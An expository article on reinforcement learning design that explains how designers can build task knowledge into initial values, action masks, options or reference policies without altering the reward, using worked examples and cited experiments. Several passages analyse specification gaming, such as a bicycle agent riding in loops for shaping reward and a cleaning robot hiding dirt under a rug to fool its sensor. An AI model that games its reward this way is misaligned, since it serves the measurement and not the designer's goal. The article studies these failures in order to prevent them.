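# Building knowledge of the solution into a learning agent without putting it in the reward

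## What a designer knows and where it can be written down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers and the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools.

The people who build an agent usually know something about how to solve its task. A roboticist knows that an arm should swing in one smooth motion, and a puzzle maker knows which key opens which door. Without such knowledge, an agent may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. The designer can add reward for behaving in the approved way, which makes the reward a shaped reward, or leave the reward alone and put the knowledge in one of several other parts of the system.

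### A small task: key, door, goal

In a simple puzzle, a wall with a locked door divides a small grid of squares. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and reach a goal square on the far side. Syed (2026) trained agents on puzzles like this one in *The Mechanism Matters*. This example is enough to introduce the vocabulary, which follows the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

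At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Here it can consist of the agent's position and heading, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Position alone is not enough, because the right move from a given square depends on whether the agent already has the key. The actions are to turn, step forward, pick up an object and toggle a door. Each is a primitive action, meaning that it lasts one time step. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step.

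The agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal has a return from the start of $0.9^9$, about 0.39, if it gets there on its tenth action, and about 0.14 if it takes twenty. Without the discount, both returns would be 1. An exercise in the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a maze-running robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Its designer wonders why it never gets any faster. The reason is that quick and slow escapes have the same return. A common alternative is to give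 the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Under the best policy, a state one move from the goal has value 1, a state two moves away has value 0.9, a state three moves away has value 0.81, and so on back through the door and the key to the starting square. A related function, $q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return of taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had these action values for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value at each step.

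An untrained agent has to find the key, the door and the goal by chance, in that order, before it receives a nonzero reward. In Syed's experiments, a standard learning algorithm with no help solved a five-by-five version of the puzzle in 21 of 30 training runs, so a hint could help even on a puzzle this small.

### Where the agent stops and the world begins

The designer chose the list of actions above, though it looks natural. Sutton and Barto make the point with an exercise about driving. The actions could be what the driver does with the accelerator, steering wheel and brake. They could be defined farther out, as torques on the tyres, or farther in, as muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs. They could also be choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto ask which level is right and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one, and leave the student to answer.

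The choice of actions determines how much the agent has to learn. An agent that drives by commanding muscle twitches must learn how to hold a wheel. If its actions are destinations, another system has to do the driving, and whoever built that system has already decided how the car takes a corner. The agent cannot learn a better way to corner, because its actions don't control cornering.

As a working rule, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, even though they are inside the robot. It always includes the computation of the reward, because that defines the task. The agent may still know how its motors or rewards work, since the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

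Moving the boundary between agent and environment sometimes changes only the description. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns Atari games from screen images, which the engineers first shrink to a lower resolution. One can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the agent. The optimal value function generally differs between the two descriptions, yet many learning algorithms behave identically under both. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0, a single available action, and a learner that can only represent one estimate, 0.5, for both. If one describes the problem as two situations that the learner confuses, a standard theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least −0.5. If one describes it as a single situation with a random reward, the theorem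 guarantees at least 0.5, even though the learner is the same. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agency in general and argues, on philosophical grounds and without a formal proof, that nearly every agent admits many plausible boundaries.

The other kind of move is the one that matters to a designer. It shifts some of the work from the part that learns to a part that stays fixed, which changes what the agent can do, whatever the two parts are called.

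Engineers face the same choice with language models, which write text in tokens (words or fragments of words). *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey (Zhang, 2026), says that the action is the next token when a model is trained on mathematics problems, but a complete response when it works through many rounds of tool use. The survey cites one set-up for software-repair tasks in which agents averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens, so an engineer can treat such a run as a few dozen decisions or as many thousands. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises an older practice, training a model on human preferences between answers, as an episode that ends after a single action, the whole answer.

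### What to achieve, and how

Sutton and Barto say that a designer should use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program that is also rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and lose the game. In a footnote, they name the initial policy and the initial value function as better places for knowledge of how to win.

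A later chapter shows how the second of these works. Suppose the learner estimates values as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. The designer adds a guess $v_0(s)$ to the sum:

$$\hat v(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(s)$ holds the features and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights that the learner adjusts. With all weights at zero, the estimate for each state equals the designer's guess, and experience then moves the weights. Sutton and Barto note that the features still determine how good the final solution is, and that the guess will not always speed up learning. A bad guess can slow learning considerably, since an agent that begins by rating the door as worthless may take a while to try it. But the agent gets no reward for agreeing with the guess.

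The distinction between what to achieve and how to achieve it is less clear than the advice suggests. The same textbook describes a robot arm that picks up objects and places them, with a reward of 1 per object and a small penalty for jerky motion. If the designer wants smooth motion even when it doesn't help the arm place objects, perhaps to reduce wear on the gears, the penalty is part of the goal. If the designer only believes that smooth arms drop fewer objects, the same code puts a hint about method into the reward.

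The advice is a sound default with known exceptions. Sutton and Barto accept that the agent's reward need not always match the designer's goal exactly. They report computational experiments in which an agent with limited time, computing power or information came closer to the designer's goal when it pursued a different one. They also give the example of taste in animals. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which works well enough where it evolved but can fail badly elsewhere.

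### Seven places for the same knowledge

The footnote lists two places to put a designer's knowledge, and engineers have found more. Suppose the designer of the key-and-door puzzle wants to build in how keys and doors work while keeping the reward at 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Where the knowledge goes | What the designer does in the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Initial policy or values | Start with a high value for every state in which the agent holds the key |
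| Set of actions | Offer the toggle action only when the agent faces a door |
| Controller beneath the actions | Let the agent name a square, and have a fixed routine walk it there |
| Multi-step actions | Offer "fetch the key" as a single choice |
| Form of the policy | Use a rule that looks only at the direction of the next object needed |
| Reference policy | Penalise departures from a hand-written policy that goes to the key first |
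| Tools of a language-model agent | Give a language model that plays the puzzle a function that unlocks a named door |

Real systems use all of these. For initial values, Sutton and Barto describe work at Adobe by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh on a program that chose which offer a bank's website showed each visitor, with the goal of getting more clicks over many visits. The designers already had an estimate of how likely each visitor was to click immediately, and they used it for the program's starting action values. The program then had to learn only how much later clicks added to those values.

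A designer can build knowledge into the set of actions, as the textbook's example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office shows. When its battery is low, the robot may search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. When the battery is high, the designers leave out recharging because it would always be foolish. This is right within their model, because recharging from a high battery earns nothing and leaves the battery high, while waiting also leaves it high and may bring in a can. But the model has only two battery levels, and waiting uses no charge. A real battery drains while the robot stands still, so ruling out recharging on the basis of this simple model could be a mistake.

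The same robot has a multi-step action, "search," which is a single choice for the learner. It means driving around for a certain period while navigation and arm control run. The general form of such an action is called an option, and it has its own policy and its own rule for when to stop.

In much industrial equipment, the learner acts through fixed controllers. In the textbook's bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria produce a useful chemical, the agent picks target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers work the heaters and motors to reach them. The learner can also work alongside an existing controller. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) describes residual reinforcement learning, in which the machine executes the sum of two actions, one from a controller engineers designed beforehand and one from a policy that learns to correct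 it.

A designer can put knowledge into the form of the policy, which is easy to overlook because every policy has one. An engineer who wants a robot to hit a ball can supply a formula for a smooth swing and let the learner set a few numbers in it, such as the speed and the end point. The robot then cannot produce a jerky swing. Jiang's shrunken Atari screens restrict the policy in the same way, because it cannot respond to details that the shrinking removed.

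A reference policy matters most in training language models. The trainers begin with a model that already writes well and reward it for better answers, while a KL penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this constraint as standard and says its purpose is to prevent degenerate solutions. The reference policy is the closest of the seven places to the reward, because the learner maximises the reward minus the penalty.

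Language-model agents also act through tools. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) defines the actions of such an agent as all possible text plus a fixed set of functions and their permitted arguments. A search for "Einstein" would be one action. Zhang and colleagues add that one action may stand for a sequence of simpler ones, much like the robot's search. The engineers who write the functions decide what those functions can do, and so does whoever builds the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and returns their results.

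### Whether the goal stays intact

None of these changes, except possibly the reference policy, alters the agent's reward. They can still keep the agent from reaching the goal, as happened in Syed's experiments. Syed supplied the same facts about keys and doors in three ways: as extra inputs to the agent, as a mask that removes actions, and as an added reward whose mathematical form leaves the best policy unchanged. When the facts were correct, the mask produced the fastest learning, slightly ahead of the added reward, and the extra inputs made little difference. When Syed corrupted the facts, agents with the added reward did about as well as agents with no help, but agents with the mask did worse. The corrupted mask blocked about 82 per cent of the moments at which a randomly moving agent could have picked up the key or opened the door. This is one author's preprint on toy puzzles, but it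 clearly shows how a wrong mask can prevent an agent from reaching the goal even when the reward for reaching it is still there.

Removing the help later raises a separate problem. In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that designers can use a theorem to identify which reward terms they can drop without changing the best policy, but that no such theorem covers a correction added to the agent's actions. In their tests, removing the correction barely lowered the agents' scores when the underlying policy's last layer could reproduce it exactly. Removing a more complicated correction lowered scores, normalised for each task, by between 0.44 and 0.78.

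Leaving the reward unchanged is therefore not enough to keep the goal intact. For each place where a designer can write down how to solve a task, we need to test whether an agent trained with knowledge there still pursues what the designer wanted and can still achieve it.

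## Changed incentives versus removed possibilities

An agent may never reach its goal because another behavior earns more reward, or because no policy available to it reaches the goal. Designers cause the first problem by changing the reward and the second by removing policies. More training makes the first agent better at the wrong behavior and does not help the second.

To define the two cases, let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of the task under reward $R$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the agent can express given its actions, controller and architecture. Suppose $R$ is the true reward, which specifies what the designer wants achieved.

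A change from $R$ to some other reward $R'$ is an incentive distortion if it alters which of two policies scores higher. That is, for some $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in the policy set,

$$J_R(\pi_1) > J_R(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R'}(\pi_1) < J_{R'}(\pi_2)$$

A feasible-set restriction replaces $\Pi$ with a smaller set $\Pi'$ and leaves the reward alone.

A restriction can never reverse the ranking of two policies that both remain. The proof takes one line: $J_R(\pi)$ depends on the reward, the environment and the policy, and the designer has changed none of them. Disqualifying one runner does not change the other runners' times. It can change who wins, though, and the cost of that is the restriction loss:

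$$L(\Pi') = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_R(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J_R(\pi)$$

The loss is never negative, because removing policies cannot improve the best one available. It is zero when the designer leaves at least one optimal policy in the set. For example, in the two-level battery model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the can-collecting robot loses nothing if it cannot recharge when its battery is high.

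### A shortcut, a checkpoint and a bonus

A small example shows how the two changes differ. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal, and the discount rate is 0.9. From the starting square, a shortcut reaches the goal on step 2. A longer route enters a checkpoint square on step 2 and reaches the goal on step 4. The discounted return is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the shortcut and $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ for the longer route.

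Now suppose the designer doesn't know about the shortcut and believes that every good solution goes through the checkpoint. To speed up learning, the designer pays a bonus of 2 each time the agent enters that square. An agent that passes through once collects $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ on the way and 7.29 at the end, or 9.09 in total, slightly more than the shortcut. But the agent can do better still by stepping off the checkpoint and back on for ever. It then collects the bonus on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on:

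$$2\,(0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots) = \frac{1.8}{1 - 0.81} \approx 9.47$$

| What the agent does | True return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut | 9 | 9 |
| Passes through the checkpoint once | 7.29 | 9.09 |
| Steps on and off the checkpoint for ever | 0 | 9.47 |

The bonus makes the loop earn more reward than reaching the goal. An agent that learns perfectly under the shaped reward therefore never reaches the goal, and a better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

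No size of bonus makes the designer's intended behaviour, one pass through the checkpoint and on to the goal, the single best choice. With a bonus of exactly 1.9, all three behaviours have a return of 9. The shortcut is best if the bonus is smaller, and the loop is best if it is larger. The designer could give the bonus only on the first entry, which requires the state to record whether the agent has already been there. That removes the incentive to loop, but the detour still has a return of 9.09 against 9 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the detour and gives up 1.71 of true return.

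The designer could instead build the same belief into the policy set by removing the shortcut, for example by blocking the action that leads into it. The best remaining policy is the longer route, with a true return of 7.29, so the restriction loss is $9 - 7.29 = 1.71$, the same as the loss from the one-time bonus. This agent can still use the loop but has no reason to, because the loop gives no reward.

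The restriction is no longer the safer choice if someone has locked a door between the checkpoint and the goal. Every policy available to the restricted agent then has a return of 0. The restriction loss is now 9, and training cannot reduce it because the agent cannot try the one path that works. The agent with the one-time bonus can still take the shortcut and will come to prefer it, since visiting the checkpoint can no longer lead to the goal. A mistaken restriction is therefore permanent, whereas a mistaken bonus need not be. Syed's corrupted action masks permanently blocked the solution in this way in the key-and-door puzzles.

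### The bicycle that rode in a loop

A well-known early experiment produced something very like the checkpoint loop. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a particular place.

An agent learning only to balance a bicycle needed no hints. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine, that the only signal was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The longest ride in the first 151 attempts of one run covered seven metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay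 up for 1,000 seconds.

Riding to a goal is harder, because the agent must learn to steer towards it while still learning not to fall. Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent extra reward for progress towards the goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collected this reward again on every lap, because riding away from the goal carried no penalty, according to *Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a set of online reading notes. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task.

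An obvious fix is to subtract as much reward for moving away from the goal as the agent gets for moving toward it. Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of test environments, does this in its navigation tasks. Its *Goal* documentation defines a reward proportional to the agent's previous distance from the goal minus its current distance. A cyclist who rides a full loop therefore gets no net reward for it.

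With discounting, however, the reward and the penalty do not quite cancel, because the reward comes first and counts for more. In the checkpoint example, a reward of 2 on entry and a penalty of 2 on exit give the endless loop a return of about 0.95. That is too little to draw the agent away from a goal worth 10, but it could be enough in a task with smaller rewards.

### A bonus the agent must pay back

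Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that cancels exactly. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state seems. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives this amount on top of the ordinary reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

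Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 2 and every other square has a potential of 0. Entering the checkpoint now adds $0.9 \times 2 - 0 = 1.8$ to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 2. The agent enters on step 2, so the entry adds $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$ to the return from the start. If the agent leaves on step 3, the exit subtracts $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$. Every trip on and off the checkpoint therefore adds nothing overall, and the endless loop again has a return of 0. Waiting on the square doesn't help either, because each step there subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and over an endless stay the discounted total is the same 1.62. The longer route's return is again 7.29, and the shortcut's is still 9.

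The general argument works in the same way. Over an episode of $T$ steps that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice under the same discount, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only those for the first and last states remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, or if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence that number, because it has not yet acted when the episode begins. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies does not change. This is also true within any smaller set of policies, so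 a designer can combine this kind of shaping with a restriction on which policies are available.

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. If the designer knows nothing more about the task, any added reward that lacks this form may change the best policy, and they traced several familiar shaping failures to such rewards. A designer who does know more can sometimes use other rewards safely. In the example, a plain bonus of 1 at the checkpoint lacks the safe form but does no harm, because the shortcut is worth 9, one pass through the checkpoint 8.19 and the loop 4.74. The designer can be sure of this only by knowing what the shortcut is worth. In a puzzle whose goal was worth 1, the same bonus would make the loop the best policy by a wide margin. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that keep the same policies optimal in a known task.

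The zero potential at the end of an episode is easy to get wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, and also in the state where a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent keeps shaping reward that should have been cancelled. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 12 and the program stops each episode after two steps. An agent that walks to the checkpoint then keeps $0.81 \times 12 = 9.72$ without having achieved anything, which is more than the 9 it would get from the shortcut.

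### The same hint as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping adds numbers to the reward, but it has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated action values $Q(s,a)$. After each step, the agent moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The first agent receives shaping rewards, while the second receives only the ordinary reward $r$ but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$.

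The gap between the first agent's estimate and what it has just experienced is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The second agent's table holds $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, so its gap is

$$\delta' = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The two expressions contain the same terms, so both agents change their tables by the same amount, and the tables still differ by exactly $\Phi$ after the next step. In the checkpoint example, with all other entries at 0, the first agent gets 1.8 for entering the square. The second gets nothing, but it enters a state it already values at 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting.

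After the same experiences, the two agents also choose their next action with the same probabilities under nearly all the usual selection rules. These rules depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, and the second agent leaves those differences unchanged because it adds the same amount to each value. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest value, doing so except for an occasional random move, and choosing at random with higher-valued actions more likely.

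The safe form of shaping therefore belongs with the initial values in the first row of the earlier table of places for a designer's knowledge. The equivalence also helps explain why Syed's agents coped with a wrong hint in this form. Experience can correct a wrong guess as long as the agent can still reach the states that would correct it.

Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning and says it extends to several related methods. It applies most directly when the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, and in that case Wiewiora suggests setting the initial values instead of shaping. With a neural network, a designer cannot easily set the initial estimate for each state, so adding the reward may be more practical. The result also requires the potential to stay fixed during training. Müller and Kudenko cite earlier work showing that a potential that changes over time still preserves the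 best policy, but that its effect on learning no longer matches any choice of initial values.

### What happens before training finishes

The guarantee covers only the ranking of policies, not which policy the agent has found when the engineers stop training. Starting values strongly influence which one it finds. Wiewiora points out that if these values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. If they are optimistic and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially.

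Müller and Kudenko tested this with the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, which gives every best action a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action less. The task was to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the other. Agents whose table entries all started at 0 learned quickly, but their performance took a while to settle. Starting at 0.01 fixed this. Agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, even with this potential. Starting too high makes untried actions look better than the right one, so the agent has to try everything, perhaps several times. Starting too low can make the first action it tries look good, even if that action is wrong.

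They fix this by shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant. For a task that gives a reward only at the goal, this means subtracting the starting value from the potential. Wiewiora's result explains why this works. Learning depends on the sum of the starting value and the potential, and the shift corrects that sum. In a second set of grid experiments, with a potential based on distance to the goal, only agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

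The shift worked less well when the reward was −1 per step, because Müller and Kudenko had to leave the potential at 0 wherever an episode ended. A large downward shift elsewhere therefore made any ending look like a big gain, including the arbitrary cut-off at 250 steps. Some agents kept returning to the square where the program had once cut them off. Runs either succeeded very quickly or failed throughout training, though in theory the failing agents would have recovered with enough random exploration.

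Potentials can even discourage small steps in the right direction. With a discount rate of 0.9, moving from a state with potential 9 to a better one with potential 9.5 earns a penalty of $0.9 \times 9.5 - 9 = -0.45$. These penalties and bonuses cancel out over the whole episode, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid the move.

Limited training is also the main argument for accepting a restriction loss. An agent's return falls short of the best possible return by the restriction loss plus the gap between what it achieves and what the best policy it still has would achieve. Removing policies adds to the restriction loss but can shrink that gap, because the agent has less to search through. Suppose an agent in the checkpoint example found the shortcut in 70 per cent of training runs, about as often as Syed's unaided agents solved their small puzzle, and got nothing in the rest.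 Its average return would be $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$. An agent without the shortcut that always found the longer route would get 7.29, so the restriction would be worthwhile until the training budget grew large enough to make the shortcut easy to find.

### When the reward was wrong to begin with

So far we have assumed that the designer starts from the true reward, but the reward in the code is often a proxy that is easier to measure. Both potential-based shaping and restriction then preserve the proxy's ranking of policies, including its mistakes.

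In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that only counts squares that don't look dirty. Osei added potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards dirt and then towards the bin. After training, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin, because the shaping left the incentives unchanged and they favoured using the rug.

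Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt on board. Covering a patch earned a reward of 1 but incurred a penalty of 2, for a net loss of 1. The new robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Osei used only one grid layout and does not claim that the fix would work on others.

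The penalty changes the reward, but Osei also works out what would happen if the designer put a hard limit on the same behaviour. In this small world, the total gain on the sensor always equals the number of loads delivered plus the number of times the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying it. If the designer allows at most $K$ such events, for instance by blocking actions once the robot has used up its allowance, then

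$$\text{loads delivered} \ge \text{sensor gain} - K$$

With $K = 0$, the sensor's reward matches the designer's judgment for every policy that remains. The restriction would have fixed the proxy without changing it, by removing exactly the policies on which the two differed. Osei derives this bound but did not train an agent under it. The fix also depends on knowing every way to fool the sensor. If the designer noticed only that the robot could cover dirt with the rug, and deleted that action, the robot could still pick up a last load of dirt and never deliver it, a small case of an agent exploiting its reward within a restricted policy set.

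## Deciding which actions the learner may take

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to shorten its list of actions. A designer can delete an action everywhere, block it only in the states where it makes no sense, or reduce a continuous control, such as a steering wheel, to a few fixed settings. This is useful in strategy games such as Dota 2, where one well-known agent had 1,837,080 possible actions, according to *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020). Many of those actions are impossible at any given moment, such as buying an item without enough gold.

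### How a mask works

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions all have a logit of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the third is impossible in the current state. The mask replaces its logit with minus infinity, or in practice with a huge negative number such as −100,000,000. The third action's probability then becomes zero, and the other three have a probability of one third each.

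The mask also changes what the agent learns. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if a high return followed it. It moves each logit in proportion to the return multiplied by the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability. If the agent picks the first action and gets a return of 1, the logits move in these proportions:

| | First action | Second | Third (impossible) | Fourth |
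|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón proved that the second row is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies. They also tried sampling actions from the masked probabilities but computing the update from the unmasked ones. Agents trained this way still learned, but their policies changed far more abruptly between updates.

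Because of the zero in the table, the agent does not learn to avoid invalid actions. As *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out, training makes a valid action less likely if it turns out badly but does not discourage an invalid one. The agent may therefore choose an invalid action if its mask is removed.

### The same rule as a mask and as a penalty

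Huang and Ontañón's main experiment compared putting the same knowledge in the action set with putting it in the reward. Their agents' only task was to collect resources in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. They earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when it brought the resource back to base. The first of the eight parts of each command is the map square of the unit that should act. Usually only two squares hold a suitable unit, so a random choice of square is right one time in 8 on a 4-by-4 map and one time in 288 on a 24-by-24 map.

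Some agents had a mask that allowed only valid units and targets. Others could choose any square, with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid command. All agents trained for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting.

| Map | Average return with the mask | Training needed with the mask | Average return with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 8.7% | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 11.1% | 0.5 |
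| 16 × 16 | 40 | 11.5% | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 18.4% | 0.5 |

The largest penalty was the worst, or tied for worst, on every map. On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned the rule and by the end almost never named an invalid square, but they hardly ever harvested anything.

In principle, the penalty for invalid commands does not change the best policy, which makes none. But unlike the mask, it changes how the other policies rank, which makes it an incentive distortion. Ignoring the discount, suppose an agent collects 20 points while making 50 invalid commands. Its true return is 20, but a penalty of 1 per invalid command lowers its score to −30, which is worse than the 0 it would get by having a valid unit do nothing. Agents make many invalid commands at first, so early training can easily teach them to do nothing.

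*VAM* (2026), a study of action masking in chess, notes that a penalty becomes a hard mask as its size goes to infinity. This is true of the best policy, but Huang and Ontañón's results suggest that increasing the penalty is a poor way to learn that policy.

Their test covered one simple task in one game. A later comparison, in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), used a car factory's paint shop, where the agent moves cars through a buffer so that the painters change colour less often. In one set-up, an agent that lost 10 points for each invalid move needed 500,000 steps to reach positive rewards, while an agent with a mask earned them from the first episode. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since the masked agent can never incur the penalty.

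### Why rare actions disappear

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the trouble with unmasked training. They compared agents with a mask to agents without one, rather than to agents with a penalty. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. An unmasked agent tries it in many other places, and each failure lowers the action's logit. Because the network uses similar internal features in most states, the logit also falls for staircases the agent has not yet reached.

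For a simplified network with $n$ actions, they prove that the probability of choosing such an action $a$, at the first state $s^*$ where it would work, obeys

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Here $K_T$ is the total downward push after $T$ updates. With 43 actions and a push of 5, the probability is at most 0.00016. In the experiments, the unmasked agents' probability of descending when they stood on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. For masked agents, it stayed at about 0.5 or higher.

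The mask mainly saved time, since the unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the largest network, their final average return was 43.9, against 45.6 with a mask, and in a simpler version of the game they finished slightly ahead of the masked agents.

But agents trained with a mask came to depend on it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón had seen a smaller drop, from 40 to about 26 on the 10-by-10 map and 17 on the two larger ones. To reduce this dependence, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid while it learned to act. An agent that used its own predictions as the mask scored 43.2. This method still requires correct validity labels during training.

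### Masks that give advice

The masks described so far block only actions that could not work. Stappert and colleagues also used masks to enforce rules of thumb, and these masks may block good actions too.

In one task, the agent may switch off a company's air conditioning three times a day and must keep electricity use below a threshold of 1.24. The day is divided into 96 quarter-hour steps, and an agent that chooses at random whether to switch off at each step uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half on average. Without a mask, trained agents solved none of the test days. With a mask that allowed switching off only when forecast use was at least 1.2, they solved every test day if the forecasts were perfect, and between 34 and 85 per cent of them if the forecasts were noisy. A mask with a looser limit of 0.6 was no better than no mask.

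In the third task, ordering stock, the masks kept orders near or above the amount given by a standard rule of topping up to a fixed level. This rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item and delivery times were random, the masks cut the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 or 8.11, depending on the mask. When the two costs were equal, the masks raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 or 3.79. Stappert and colleagues trained only one agent per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits a restriction loss, because the masks relied on an assumption about costs and became harmful when those costs changed.

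### Fewer and coarser actions

Researchers who train agents to play games often shorten the list of actions before training begins. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is an early systematic study of this practice by Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020). They deleted actions, replaced continuous controls with discrete ones, and merged combinations of buttons into single actions.

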